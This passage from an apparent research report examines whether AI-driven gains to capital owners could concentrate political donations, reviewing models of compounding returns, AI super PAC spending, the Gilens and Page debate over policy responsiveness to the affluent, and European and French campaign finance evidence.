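Albrecht thinks capital's share of income might settle at 60% or 70%. A rise from 40% to 70% would already multiply owners' income relative to workers' by 3.5, so the difference between 70% and 100% matters less for political budgets than it might seem.

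Autor and Kausik (2026) prove in *Resolving the automation paradox* that automation in a competitive economy can raise wages while reducing labour's share of income. If an economy doubled in size while labour's share fell from 60% to 45%, total wages would rise by half. But capital income would be 2.75 times as high, so capital owners could more easily outspend everyone else in politics.

### How unequal returns compound

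If two people each have $100 million and spend none of it, and one earns 8% a year while the other earns 4%, their fortunes will be worth about $400 million and $203 million after 18 years. The ratio between the fortunes after t years is (1.08/1.04)ᵗ, which doubles roughly every 18 years, so after 55 years one is about eight times the size of the other.

Large investors often earn more. Trammell and Patel cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the biggest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, because they could hire better managers and choose from more investments. Many fast-growing AI companies have also been private, so ordinary savers could not buy their shares directly. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. AI might narrow the gap by giving small savers better advice or making it easier for them to pool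 their money.

Economists disagree about how long automation raises returns on capital. In many standard models, higher returns lead people to build more machines until the return falls back to normal, and workers receive the lasting gains. Korinek and colleagues describe this as the models' long-run outcome, but they expect capital to adjust more slowly in the years to 2030.

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, instead assume that every household runs a constant risk of losing its wealth, for example because an heir spends it all. Households therefore hold more capital only if it earns more. The return exceeds their rate of impatience by p × s × α, where p is the yearly risk of losing the fortune, s measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption, and α is capital's share of income after depreciation. Automation raises α, which permanently raises the return, so the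 fortunes that survive grow faster.

Moll and colleagues used an extended version of the model to estimate the effect of automating routine jobs since 1980. In the model, automation produced about 75% of the measured increase in inequality at the very top of the income distribution. Their figures imply that the share of the top 1%'s income going to its richest tenth rose from about 35% to about 45%. The estimate may be too high, because they set the amount of automation to match the whole fall in labour's share of income, and some economists attribute much of that fall to housing and to companies' power to raise prices.

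Wossnig's simulation also shows that wealth becomes much more concentrated when returns are more unequal. It follows 2,000 households, each with a rate of return that tends to persist from year to year. When the standard deviation of these returns is 3 percentage points, the richest 1% end up with about 12% of all wealth. Their share rises to 24% at 5 points and 39% at 7 points. A forecast of who will own an automated economy therefore depends heavily on this standard deviation, which economists have not measured well.

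Compounding takes decades, but a successful company can make its founders rich in a few years. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, distinguish the surplus that innovators earn from the wider changes in wages and returns that their inventions cause. Innovators generally earn more than their inventions cost them, unless rivals can enter the market freely. This surplus probably creates new political donors faster than the wider changes do, because it goes first to founders, early employees and investors.

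### Who owns capital now

American wealth is already much more concentrated than income. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

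The kind of wealth people own also matters. The poorest half of Americans have about half of their wealth in property, usually their own homes. A cheap house produces nothing particularly useful to an automated economy, while shares in the companies that make or use the machines could become far more valuable.

Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that the quality-adjusted stock of AI hardware rose from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, in 2019 dollars. The 2024 figure was still less than 5% of the value of the country's buildings and other structures. But a company's market value also reflects the profits investors expect, so AI fortunes can grow well before AI equipment makes up much of the economy.

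### Competition, cheap AI, pensions and taxes

Competition could shrink AI companies' profits. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) argues that AI makes it easier for small firms to enter many markets, and that open-source software gives them cheap access to it. The paper finds little support in the research for fears of lasting monopoly, but it accepts that the development of AI models may remain concentrated. Many of today's AI donors made or invested their money in that business.

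Wossnig simulated how competition between AI companies would affect who owns the capital in a country that buys its AI from abroad. If the companies can keep charging well above their costs and reinvest the profits in that country, foreign owners end up with about 69% of its capital. If competition removes that extra profit, their stake falls towards zero. Wossnig also notes that the leading AI companies were still losing money in mid-2026, and that Chinese companies release strong models for free. The large, lasting profits that would support trillion-dollar fortunes are therefore still an assumption.

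Falling prices pass some of AI's gains to users. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that the quality-adjusted price of AI hardware fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024, or about 27% a year. Cheap AI could also help a poorly funded candidate write speeches or make advertisements. But lower prices may only change who gets rich. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, once machines can do all human work, the long-run gains go to the owners of whatever people and machines can't produce more of. If that were land, landowners could become the major donors.

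Pensions and other savings spread the gains more widely. Around 58% of Americans own at least some shares, though most of them own few. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) compares two possible economies. Household consumption falls in the first, where a few people own the gains from automation and low-skilled workers are badly exposed to it. Consumption rises in the second, where ownership is broader, productivity rises more and fewer workers are exposed. Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the two. Because several assumptions differ at once, the comparison can't show the effect of broad ownership alone.

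Even if pensions spread income well, they do much less to spread political influence. Ten million savers with $100,000 each would together own a trillion dollars. Each would have to donate $100 to match one trillionaire's gift of $1 billion, and somebody would have to organise them.

Governments could also tax the gains. If both owners in the earlier example were taxed at 25% of their returns, they would keep 6% and 3%, and the ratio between their fortunes would take 24 years to double instead of 18. To stop the ratio from growing, the government would have to take half of the larger owner's return and none of the smaller owner's. This is why Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries. Albrecht objects that while firms still need workers, taxing capital reduces investment and therefore wages. But the kind of tax that Przeworski and Wallerstein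 studied, which lets companies deduct what they invest, would avoid much of that damage.

In Wossnig's simulation, a wealth tax of 2% a year cuts the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15. The effect is so large partly because the state takes over shares without a legal fight or a fall in their price. The later the tax begins, the more unequal the final distribution is.

Wossnig acknowledges that the simulation leaves out lobbying, although owners would lobby and threaten to withdraw. Korinek and Stiglitz set the politics aside as a "maybe even more difficult" question, and Korinek and colleagues also leave politics out. Their models can show what a tax would do, but not whether any party would propose one. If owners used their money to keep parties from proposing such taxes, wealth could become more concentrated than the models predict.

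### From fortunes to political budgets

AI super PACs spent about $79 million on the 2026 elections. Someone with a trillion dollars could spend $1 billion, about 13 times as much, and use only 0.1% of their fortune. At a 4% annual return, they would earn that money back in about nine days.

A billion dollars would be a very large sum even in American politics, equal to 28% of the roughly $3.56 billion that all House and Senate candidates had raised for the 2026 elections, according to USAFacts' *How much money are candidates raising for the 2026 midterm?* (2026). By late June, the country's top donors had together given just over $1.3 billion, according to a Washington Post analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Top Donors Pour $1.3 Billion Into Midterms* (2026).

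But a person who becomes ten times richer may not give ten times as much. The table shows how much a donor who gives $100 million from a $100 billion fortune might give if that fortune grew to $1 trillion. The elasticity of giving is the percentage by which donations rise when wealth rises by 1%.

| Elasticity of giving | Donation after the fortune grows tenfold |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million |
| 0.5 | $316 million |
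| 1 | $1 billion |
| 1.5 | $3.2 billion |

The elasticity also determines how total giving changes when ownership becomes more concentrated. Ten people with $100 billion each would give $1 billion in total. If one person owned all ten fortunes, that person would also give $1 billion at an elasticity of 1, but only $316 million at 0.5. Concentration could therefore reduce total political spending while putting all of it under one person's control.

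Ansolabehere and colleagues found that top executives gave about 0.05% of their income in political contributions around 2000. At that rate, a trillionaire earning $40 billion a year would give $20 million a year, or $40 million over a two-year election cycle. That would make the trillionaire a major donor, but it is only 4% of the $1 billion in the earlier comparison.

The richest Americans have since given far more to politicians. The New York Times found that 300 billionaires and their close relatives gave more than $3 billion in the 2024 federal elections, or 19% of all contributions. Each family gave about $10 million on average, as much as 100,000 typical donors combined. *The Scale of Billionaires’ Campaign Donations Is Overwhelming U.S. Politics*, Reader Supported News' republication of the analysis, puts billionaires' share at 0.3% before the Supreme Court loosened the rules in 2010.

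Growing fortunes can explain only part of that change. If billionaires' total wealth had grown tenfold while they gave the same proportion of it, and everyone else's donations had stayed the same, billionaires' share of donations would have risen from 0.3% to about 3%. Most of the increase to 19% must have come from the new freedom to give to super PACs, or from a greater desire to use it.

A few people account for much of the money. Elon Musk gave $278 million in the 2024 cycle and the financier Jeff Yass gave $102 million, according to *No Kings–No Billionaire Kingmakers, Either* by Americans for Tax Fairness, a group that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich. Together they gave about an eighth of what the Times counted for all 300 families. Musk had given $90 million towards the 2026 midterms by late July, according to *Money usually wins elections* (Lake, 2026). Midterms usually attract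 less money than presidential elections, but the drop shows that even the richest donors don't have a fixed political budget. Similarly, Greg Brockman decided not to make his second $25 million gift.

These figures also leave out billionaires who gave little or nothing, so they can't show how much a typical owner would give after becoming richer. A better test would follow the same people as their fortunes rose and fell, and compare them with others whose wealth hardly changed. Researchers could compare the political giving of AI employees and investors before and after they could first sell their shares.

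Companies can also spend their profits directly on politics, even if no one becomes a billionaire. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counted $517 million in corporate spending on the 2026 federal elections. Cryptocurrency, AI, large technology and online betting companies supplied $294 million of it. The $517 million was nearly a third of what companies had spent on federal elections since 2010. This weakens Tullock's old observation that American companies spend surprisingly little on politics, at least for young industries whose rules are still undecided.

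In the extreme scenario for 2030, capital income is about 80% higher than it would have been without AI. If owners kept giving the same proportion of their income to politics, their political spending would also be about 80% higher. That increase is substantial but much smaller than the change in billionaires' share of contributions since 2010. A thirteenfold increase over what AI super PACs spent in 2026 would require a few people to own far more of that capital, or to be much more willing to spend it on politics.

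## Does US policy follow the affluent?

Richer owners would have more money to spend on politics, but the spending would give them power only if policy moved toward what they wanted. Political scientists have looked for this kind of influence by comparing what Americans at different incomes wanted with what the federal government then did. Martin Gilens, then at Princeton University, assembled the most comprehensive data on the question. He concluded that policy responds to people near the top of the income scale and hardly at all to anyone else. Several critics have drawn different conclusions from the same data.

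### From poll questions to a measure of influence

Gilens and his assistants started with national surveys from 1981 to 2002 that asked people whether they favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. They searched news reports, government data and academic papers to find out whether each change happened within four years. After dropping constitutional amendments, Supreme Court rulings and changes that the government made only in part, they had 1,779 proposals.

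Income bands differ between surveys, so Gilens estimated support at fixed points on the income scale. His three main groups are the poor (10th percentile), the middle (50th), and the affluent (90th).

The simplest way to connect support with policy is a straight line:

chance of adoption = *a* + *b* × support

The slope, *b*, measures policy responsiveness, which is how much the chance of adoption rises with a group's support. The intercept, *a*, is the chance that the government adopts a proposal nobody in the group supports. If *a* is 10% and *b* is 0.5, the government adopts 30% of the proposals that have 40% support and 50% of those that have 80% support. Gilens used a curved version of this line, called a logistic regression, so his estimates of *b* are not in percentage points. But zero still means that adoption is unrelated to the group's support, and a larger number still means a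 stronger relationship.

### What Gilens and Page found

In his 2012 book *Affluence and Influence*, Gilens estimated *b* at 0.31 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent across all the proposals. But the two groups often want the same things, so a government that listened only to the affluent would still seem to respond to the poor. Gilens therefore also estimated *b* for the 723 proposals on which their preferences differed by more than 10 percentage points, and found 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. Even people at the 70th income percentile seemed powerless when they disagreed with the affluent. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, reproduced these results exactly but argued that they are misleading.

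*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) then added the positions of interest groups, from unions and the pensioners' organisation AARP to the US Chamber of Commerce and large industries. It estimated the influence of middle-income people, the affluent and interest groups, first separately and then together. Its scale differs from the book's, so readers can't compare the two sets of coefficients.

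| Whose preferences | Coefficient on its own | Coefficient with the other two included |
|---|---|---|
| The middle (50th percentile) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent (90th percentile) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In Gilens and Page's combined model, a proposal that one in five affluent people favoured had about an 18% chance of adoption, and one that four in five favoured had a 45% chance. The chance stayed at around 30% whether few or many middle-income people were in favour. Several news organisations reported that the United States was an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page had not drawn that conclusion.

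The model explains only about 7% of the variation in what the government adopted. Gilens and Page suggest this is partly because their measures of the wealthy and of interest groups are imperfect. The low figure also means that much of policy depended on things they didn't measure.

The estimates also rely on a correction for survey error. Support among middle-income people and support among the affluent correlate at 0.94, where 1 would mean they rise and fall together perfectly. When Gilens and Page put both into an ordinary regression, they got implausible results. They blamed survey errors that affected both groups alike, and after they adjusted for these errors, the correlation fell to 0.78. Enns reports that the results change considerably depending on how much shared error one assumes, and he thinks Gilens's estimate of it is almost certainly too high.

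### Influence and getting one's way

Enns had already raised a different objection in 2015. Two groups can support every proposal to different degrees and still rank the proposals in the same order. In his example, 72% of middle-income people and 60% of the affluent want more money for schools, while 52% and 40% want a higher minimum wage. The gap is 12 points on both issues, but a government with time for only one of them would choose schools whichever group it listened to. Enns thought this might explain why middle-income voters don't revolt, because they get roughly what they want even if politicians are listening to the affluent.

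In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens (2015) answered that having influence differs from getting the outcome one wants. In his data, most of the middle agreed with most of the affluent on about 90% of the proposals. The middle would therefore have got their way that often even if the affluent had decided everything, but only for as long as the affluent kept agreeing with them. Gilens also pointed to a set of proposals on which the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to get policies they strongly favoured. Enns replied that these proposals made up only 5% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed about 20 decisions in more than two decades.

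Bashir (2015) questioned whether Gilens and Page's 2014 model could measure the influence of middle-income Americans. He simulated data in which their preferences had a coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over 20% of his trials, a similar model still estimated the middle-income coefficient at almost zero.

Gilens reran the simulation and traced this result to the way Bashir had built it. Bashir had kept only about 5% of the artificial data sets he generated, and in those the average coefficient for middle-income people was 0.11. When Gilens kept all the data sets and stopped reducing each outcome to a yes or a no, the estimate came out near zero less than 1% of the time. He seems to be right about the discarded data, but dropping the yes-or-no outcomes made his rerun less realistic in that respect, because the government either adopts a proposal or doesn't. In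 May 2016 he and Page rejected their critics' arguments on five counts in an article now on the website Good Authority.

Bashir also objected, without relying on a simulation, that the data count some decisions more than once, because pollsters often ask about the same decision many times. The data include at least nine questions about NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, and each counts as a separate victory for the affluent, though the government made only one decision.

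### Who wins when majorities disagree

*When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) counts how often each group got the outcome it wanted, instead of relying on regressions. Majorities of middle-income and affluent Americans disagreed on 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The affluent got the outcome they wanted on 98 of these (53%) and the middle on 87 (47%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bashir had already reached the same figures, which contradict Gilens and Page's statement that citizens "generally lose" when they disagree with economic elites.

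The two groups won about equally often, but in different ways. Of the middle's 87 wins, 67 were proposals it opposed that failed. The government adopted 40 of the 107 proposals that the affluent favoured and the middle opposed (37%), but only 20 of the 78 that the middle favoured and the affluent opposed (26%). With so few cases, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. If the gap is real, it matters for AI because licensing, liability rules and taxes on capital would usually need new laws, and being able to block proposals doesn't help people who want those laws passed.

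Branham and colleagues also included the poor. The table shows how often the government adopted a proposal, depending on which groups had a majority in favour.

| Groups with a majority in favour | Proposals | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 546 | 24% |
| Only the poor | 70 | 19% |
| Only the middle | 24 | 38% |
| Only the affluent | 91 | 38% |
| The poor and the middle | 54 | 20% |
| The poor and the affluent | 16 | 31% |
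| The middle and the affluent | 97 | 34% |
| All three | 881 | 40% |

The poor do worst. The government adopted proposals favoured only by the poor slightly less often than proposals favoured by no group, although that difference may be chance. Proposals that the poor and the middle both wanted did almost as badly when the affluent were opposed. But policy is hard to change whoever wants it, and even proposals with majority support in all three groups failed 60% of the time.

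The affluent got both conservative and liberal policies over the middle's objections. Branham and colleagues classified 15 of these policies as conservative, 8 as liberal and the rest as neither. One of the liberal policies was access to the abortion pill RU-486. The middle never got a conservative policy that the affluent opposed.

Only 35 of the disagreements concerned taxes, the budget or the economy, and the affluent won 20 of them. Thirty-five cases are too few to show whether the affluent have an advantage on the issues where money is most directly at stake, which would include taxes on the owners of AI.

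### How a preference gap can hide responsiveness

Enns (2026) explains the 0.02 figure that Gilens found for the poor as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship exists within each part of a data set but disappears or reverses in the combined data. The paradox can appear in a made-up example with only four proposals.

| Proposal | Poor support | Affluent support | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
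| A | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| D | 80% | 60% | 40% |

The affluent like A and B more than the poor do. Between these two, support among the poor rises by 20 points and the adoption rate rises by 10, so *b* is 0.5. The poor like C and D more than the affluent do, and between those two the adoption rate also rises by 10 points when support among the poor rises by 20.

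This relationship disappears when all four proposals are combined. The adoption rate averages 40% whether 40%, 60% or 80% of the poor support a proposal. A researcher who fitted one line to the four proposals would get a *b* of zero and might conclude that the government ignored the poor. The same method would give a *b* of 0.5 for the affluent.

The slope for the poor vanishes because two differences between the policies cancel out. At any given level of support from the poor, the government is more willing to adopt A and B than C and D, with an intercept of 20% rather than 0%. But A and B also have less support from the poor, an average of 50% against 70%.

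Enns finds a similar pattern in Gilens's 723 real proposals. The government was more likely to adopt the ones that the affluent liked more, and there were more of those. Selecting proposals by their preference gap also makes the two sets differ more. For example, if support for a proposal is at least 10 points higher among the affluent than among the poor, support among the poor cannot be above 90%.

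He tested the explanation in several ways. When he let the two sets have different intercepts, *b* for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and *b* for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. He also removed proposals until both sets had the same spread of support, which gave typical estimates of 0.44 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

Then he simulated a government that gave the poor and the affluent equal weight, and analysed 1,000 sets of its decisions with Gilens's method. The typical result was −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, very close to what Gilens had found for the real government. So even when the two groups have equal influence, Gilens's method can make it look as if the poor have none.

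Other uses of the method should have raised suspicion earlier. Kopkin and Roberts (2023) applied it to men and women in Gilens's data and found that women's preferences had essentially no relationship with policy. Mathisen (2024) made a similar comparison and found that policy moved against what women wanted. Enns applied it by party and found that policy did not respond to Democrats or independents. It is hard to believe that American governments ignored all these people for two decades.

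### Three rules that fit the same results

None of this proves that the government listens to the poor. The four invented proposals also fit a rule in which it ignores them completely:

adoption rate = 10% + 0.5 × affluent support

This gives 40% for A, 50% for B, 30% for C and 40% for D, as in the table. A rule that weights both groups equally also fits the table, as does one that counts only the poor, provided the intercepts differ.

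| Who counts | Weight on poor support | Weight on affluent support | Intercept for A and B | Intercept for C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the poor | 0.5 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| Both equally | 0.25 | 0.25 | 15% | 5% |
| Only the affluent | 0 | 0.5 | 10% | 10% |

No statistical method can distinguish these three rules using the four proposals alone, because they all predict the same adoption rates. Someone who prefers simple explanations might choose the last rule, which is the simplest because it needs only one intercept.

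Enns shows that the problem extends to the real data. He simulated a government that responded only to the affluent and analysed its decisions after removing the paradox. The estimate was 0.32 for the affluent and 0.31 for the poor, whose true figure was zero. When he simulated a government that responded only to the poor, the estimate was 0.31 for both groups. The groups' preferences are so similar, even on proposals with a preference gap, that the estimate for each group includes some of the other's influence. Enns concludes only that Gilens's data can't show whether policy responds to the poor, the affluent or both.

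But the real proposals don't fit the affluent-only rule as neatly as the invented ones do. If only affluent support counted, two proposals that the affluent liked equally would have the same chance of adoption, whatever the poor thought. In Enns's results, the odds of adoption were about twice as high when the affluent liked the proposal more than the poor did, so something other than the level of affluent support must explain the difference.

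Enns tested whether policy responds to the public as a whole by including the general public, mass-membership groups and business groups in one model, and found that all three mattered. On a common scale, the coefficient was 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence against the claim that public opinion is irrelevant. But the affluent are part of the public, and their support correlates with the public's at 0.95, so the result would look much the same if politicians followed only the affluent.

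Studies that use other data have had mixed results. Enns cites one that compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how residents of the state's richest and poorest neighbourhoods voted on the same proposals. It did not find that people with less income got less representation. Other researchers have found that the answer varies with the issue, the state and the party in power.

### What the higher intercept means

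The affluent might still seem to have won if the government is more willing to adopt the policies they like more. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised this point with Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?*, an exchange on Gelman's blog. Gelman thought the higher intercept sounded close to what people had always taken from Gilens's work. He accepted the statistical criticism but doubted that it changed the political conclusion much.

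The first of Enns's two answers is that an intercept doesn't measure responsiveness. Legislators don't know how far apart the poor and the affluent are on each proposal, so they can hardly be favoring the affluent because of the gap itself. The cause must be something correlated with the gap, such as pressure from interest groups or very rich people, or the politicians' own views.

His second answer is that the affluent don't always benefit. In 1986, 17% of them supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, compared with 6% of the poor, so the proposal belongs to the set with the higher intercept. But about 83% of the affluent didn't support the cut, so a better chance of it passing wouldn't benefit most of them. In 1995, 81% of the affluent and 94% of the poor supported government help for students who couldn't afford college. This policy belongs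 to the set with the lower intercept because the poor supported it even more than the affluent did.

These examples show that the intercept doesn't measure how often the affluent get their way, but they don't rule out an advantage for the affluent. Branham and colleagues counted outcomes on the 1,594 proposals where majorities of the middle and the affluent agreed. When both groups were in favour, the government adopted 44% of the proposals that the affluent liked more and 35% of those that the middle liked more. When both were against, it adopted 17% of the proposals that the affluent opposed more strongly and 28% of those that the middle opposed more strongly. Both differences favoured the affluent, by about 10 points.

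Gelman suggested that elected officials could seem to follow the rich without responding to income, if geography and party mostly determined their positions. In his earlier research on American states, the difference between Republican and Democratic states matched the views of their richer voters much better than those of their poorer voters.

The explanation most relevant to AI is pressure from people much richer than the affluent. If large companies or billionaires successfully pushed for a Medicare cut that most of the affluent opposed, Gilens's data would show that the affluent had lost, but not who had won.

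### The affluent are not major donors

In 2022, an American household needed an income of about $155,400 to reach the 90th percentile. Enns points out that two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn that much together. They would have to save all of it for 160 years to match the $25 million that Marc Andreessen gave to Leading the Future.

Gilens and Page knew that their affluent group was neither very rich nor very powerful, but thought its views could stand in for those of the wealthy. They cited a 2011 survey in which the preferences of the top 2% of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10%, but at only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. They argued that if the views of the affluent only approximate those of the wealthy, the wealthy must have even more influence than they had estimated. However, the top 2% make up a fifth of the top 10%, so the two groups'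 preferences were bound to be similar, which weakens this evidence.

Enns used the survey of rich people in the Chicago area to test the idea. Across 66 questions, their preferences correlated at 0.67 with the general public's, and the public's views are almost identical to the middle's. The middle and the affluent correlate at 0.94. These two figures limit how closely the affluent can resemble the very rich, because the third correlation can be no higher than

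0.94 × 0.67 + √((1 − 0.94²) × (1 − 0.67²)) ≈ 0.88

The affluent would therefore have more in common with the middle than with multimillionaires. The calculation combines two surveys that asked different questions in different years, and the Chicago one was small, so the limit is only approximate. Even so, the limit makes the affluent a poor substitute for major donors. A finding that the affluent have little extra influence, or that they dominate, wouldn't show that the same is true of billionaires.

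The survey questions in Gilens's data also end in 2002, eight years before the court decisions that led to super PACs. The data therefore don't cover any influence the largest donors have since gained from unlimited spending.

### Options that pollsters never ask about

All these studies cover only proposals that pollsters thought worth asking about. Gilens and Page note that their data include some that Washington was not seriously considering. But if donors, parties or public indifference had kept an idea out of discussion altogether, it would probably not be in the data.

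Counting only the policies that pollsters ask about can make a government look more responsive than it is. Suppose that 70% of voters would support each of ten possible AI laws, but candidates are afraid to raise four of them and pollsters never ask about those four. If the government adopts three of the other six and none of these four, a researcher would record a success rate of 50%, although the rate for all ten is 30%. The researcher wouldn't count the four missing laws as defeats for the public, but they are examples of what Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described in the 1960s as nondecisions. Enns himself says researchers should look for unequal influence in agenda-setting.

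One reader of Gelman's post suggested that the richest 1% rule but disagree among themselves, so that an idea reaches the agenda only if some of them support it. Other people's opinions could then affect the result. If so, polls could show a fairly responsive government even though the rich had chosen all the options. The reader offered this as a guess, without a test. It resembles Thomas Ferguson's principle that parties don't compete on anything that threatens all major investors.

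Gilens's data also cover only what the government did, not what candidates offered. To measure a menu effect, researchers would need a list of possible policies that didn't come from polls, such as proposals by academics or laws in force elsewhere, and a record of which ones candidates took up.

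## Are choices wider where campaign money is limited?

American data can't show why policy seems closer to what richer people want, but comparisons with other countries can help test whether donations are the reason. In Germany and Sweden, for example, election campaigns cost much less than in the United States and public subsidies pay for most of them. If richer people get their influence from donations, they should have less of an advantage there.

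Researchers can compare countries that have different campaign finance rules, or follow one country as its rules change. Most have compared countries, and most have studied what governments did rather than the choices voters had.

### Thirty European countries

Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, matched surveys of about two million people with the outcomes of roughly 3,000 policy proposals in 30 European countries between 1978 and 2017. For each proposal, they calculated the share of each income group that got the result it wanted within five years. If 60% of a group opposed a tax and the government didn't introduce it, the group scored 60%.

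| | Poorest fifth | Middle three-fifths | Richest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share who got the outcome they wanted | 53.7% | 55.1% | 57.1% |
| How often the group's majority got its way | 40% | 51% | 48% |

In the first row, the rich are 3.4 points ahead of the poor. The gap is small but consistent. It was between 2 and 5 points in most countries, and the rich did better in 92% of the years. In the second row, the middle group does best, but Persson and Sundell trust that measure less because the wording of a question can decide which side has a majority.

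Some of the gap may exist only because poorer people wanted more change. On average, 51.3% of them supported a proposal, compared with 48.0% of the rich. A government that adopted nothing would have pleased 48.7% of the poor and 52.0% of the rich, a gap of 3.3 points. But if it had adopted a quarter of the proposals, regardless of which group liked them more, the gap would have been only about 1.6 points. So unless these governments adopted almost nothing, a preference for the status quo explains only part of the advantage.

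Persson and Sundell then found no significant relationship between the gap and income inequality, campaign finance rules, union membership or voter turnout.

The result for campaign finance is weaker than it sounds. The measure covers only whether donors' names had to be made public, on a scale from 0 to 4, and leaves out caps, bans and public funding. The estimate is also imprecise. Going from no disclosure to full disclosure could have narrowed the gap by about 3 points, which is most of it, or widened it by about 5 (95% confidence interval). And because the test compares each country with itself over time, it can't detect the effect of rules that stayed the same. The similar gaps in so many countries are better evidence that something other than donations contributes to them.

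### Left-wing and right-wing governments

Political scientists have also built data sets like Martin Gilens's for Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, with nearly 2,000 proposals in total. Where support among the middle and the affluent differed by at least 10 points, the chance of adoption rose with the support of the affluent but not with that of the middle. Peter Enns criticised this method, so his warning about Simpson's paradox probably applies here too. In another comparison, which held the middle's support constant, a proposal's chance of adoption was about 9 points higher for every 10 points by which affluent support exceeded the middle's.

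That advantage depended on which parties governed. In the three countries other than Norway, the 10-point difference was associated with a 13-point higher chance of adoption when no left-wing party was in the cabinet, and a 5-point higher chance when left-wing parties held every cabinet post. In Norway the affluent had an advantage only under left-wing governments, but this reversal disappeared when the analysis was limited to economic and welfare issues.

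On those issues, left-wing governments before 1998 listened to the poor and the middle as much as to the affluent. After 1998 they were no different from right-wing governments in this respect. By then many social democratic parties had adopted more market-friendly policies. Voters could still choose between left and right, but their choice made less difference to whose views counted. This happened in countries where private campaign money is relatively unimportant.

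Two governments could favour the affluent to the same degree but consider very different policies, leaving voters with different options. The American data contain more proposals to reduce redistribution, and more radical ones, than the European data.

### How much depends on the method

*Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (Elkjær and Klitgaard, 2021) collected 1,163 estimates from 25 studies of the United States and other democracies. The most extreme finding is that policy follows the preferences of the rich and goes against those of the poor. Researchers had an 8% chance of finding this if they analysed each income group in a separate model, and a 59% chance if they analysed several groups in one model. The rich seemed better represented than the poor in 68% of cases with separate models and 88% with joint ones.

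Survey errors can distort joint models, a problem Gilens and Page also faced. Richer people tend to know more about politics, so surveys may measure their views more accurately. This alone could make the rich look more powerful than they are.

The choice of statistical model affected the results as much in Europe as in the United States. Elkjær and Klitgaard think this points to a statistical problem, since poorer people should have more real influence in countries with generous welfare states. They also describe research on 21 democracies that found short-term changes in social spending followed the preferences of the rich, while its long-run level matched what middle-income people wanted.

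Studies of other countries found the extreme pattern in about seven of ten cases, compared with three of ten for the United States. The studies of other countries used joint models more often, so the difference doesn't show that Europe is less equal. The gap between the rich and people with middle incomes was about the same in Europe and the United States.

This is fairly good evidence that the affluent can have an advantage without American levels of campaign spending. But that advantage could have different causes in different countries, and donations could still be one of the causes in the United States.

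### What parties put in their platforms

*The party road to representation* (Schakel and Burgoon, 2021) looked more directly at the choices offered to voters by studying party platforms in 39 democracies from 1985 to 2017. It compared how much people wanted governments to spend on six subjects, such as education and defence, with how much attention the platforms gave those subjects. Platforms followed the preferences of richer people more closely than those of poorer people. The difference was larger for right-wing parties than for left-wing ones, although nationalist parties seemed slightly closer to people with low and middle incomes.

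These are averages across parties, so they can hide a small party that offers exactly what poorer voters want. They also mostly measure how much parties write about a subject, and a party can write at length about welfare without proposing a new tax.

*Discreet Inequality* (Weber 2020) found that party platforms in 42 countries mostly reflected the concerns of affluent, educated and male citizens. Parties made exceptions for issues that voters found divisive or threatening, but on more ordinary issues they could ignore many people's views with little risk. This pattern resembles Pepper Culpepper's account of quiet politics, and suggests that parties would be more careful about public opinion on data centres than on how companies report AI incidents.

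### When a country changes its rules

France unexpectedly banned companies from donating to campaigns in 1995. About a third of parliamentary candidates had received money from a company in 1993. In *How Bans on Corporate Political Donations Influence Campaign Platforms*, Cagé, Le Pennec and Mougin (2026) compared how these candidates' manifestos had changed by 1997 with how other candidates' manifestos had. The state posts these two-page documents to every registered voter, so they are a good record of what candidates tell the public.

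Candidates who lost company money wrote less about their own district and more about national politics. They replaced local economic subjects such as construction and shops with social issues or foreign policy. Candidates from smaller parties changed the most, and their language also became more extreme, further left or right depending on the party.

So the source of a campaign's money can affect what voters hear from candidates, but the ban didn't clearly widen voters' policy choices. Cagé and colleagues found no significant change in how many policy topics the manifestos covered, and the candidates who changed most had almost no chance of winning. Many of the donors were probably local firms with local interests, unlike the investors who fund AI super PACs.

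Brazil has limited campaign spending and banned corporate donations. Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2022), in *Money and Politics*, found that stricter spending limits in mayoral elections attracted more candidates, who were also less wealthy, and made it harder for mayors to win re-election. Education and health services did not improve significantly in the short run. Peveri found that the ban on corporate donations reduced campaign spending but barely changed the number of candidates, their total wealth or the closeness of races. Limiting everyone's spending may open elections to newcomers more than banning one source of money does, because rich candidates can still fund their own campaigns under a ban.

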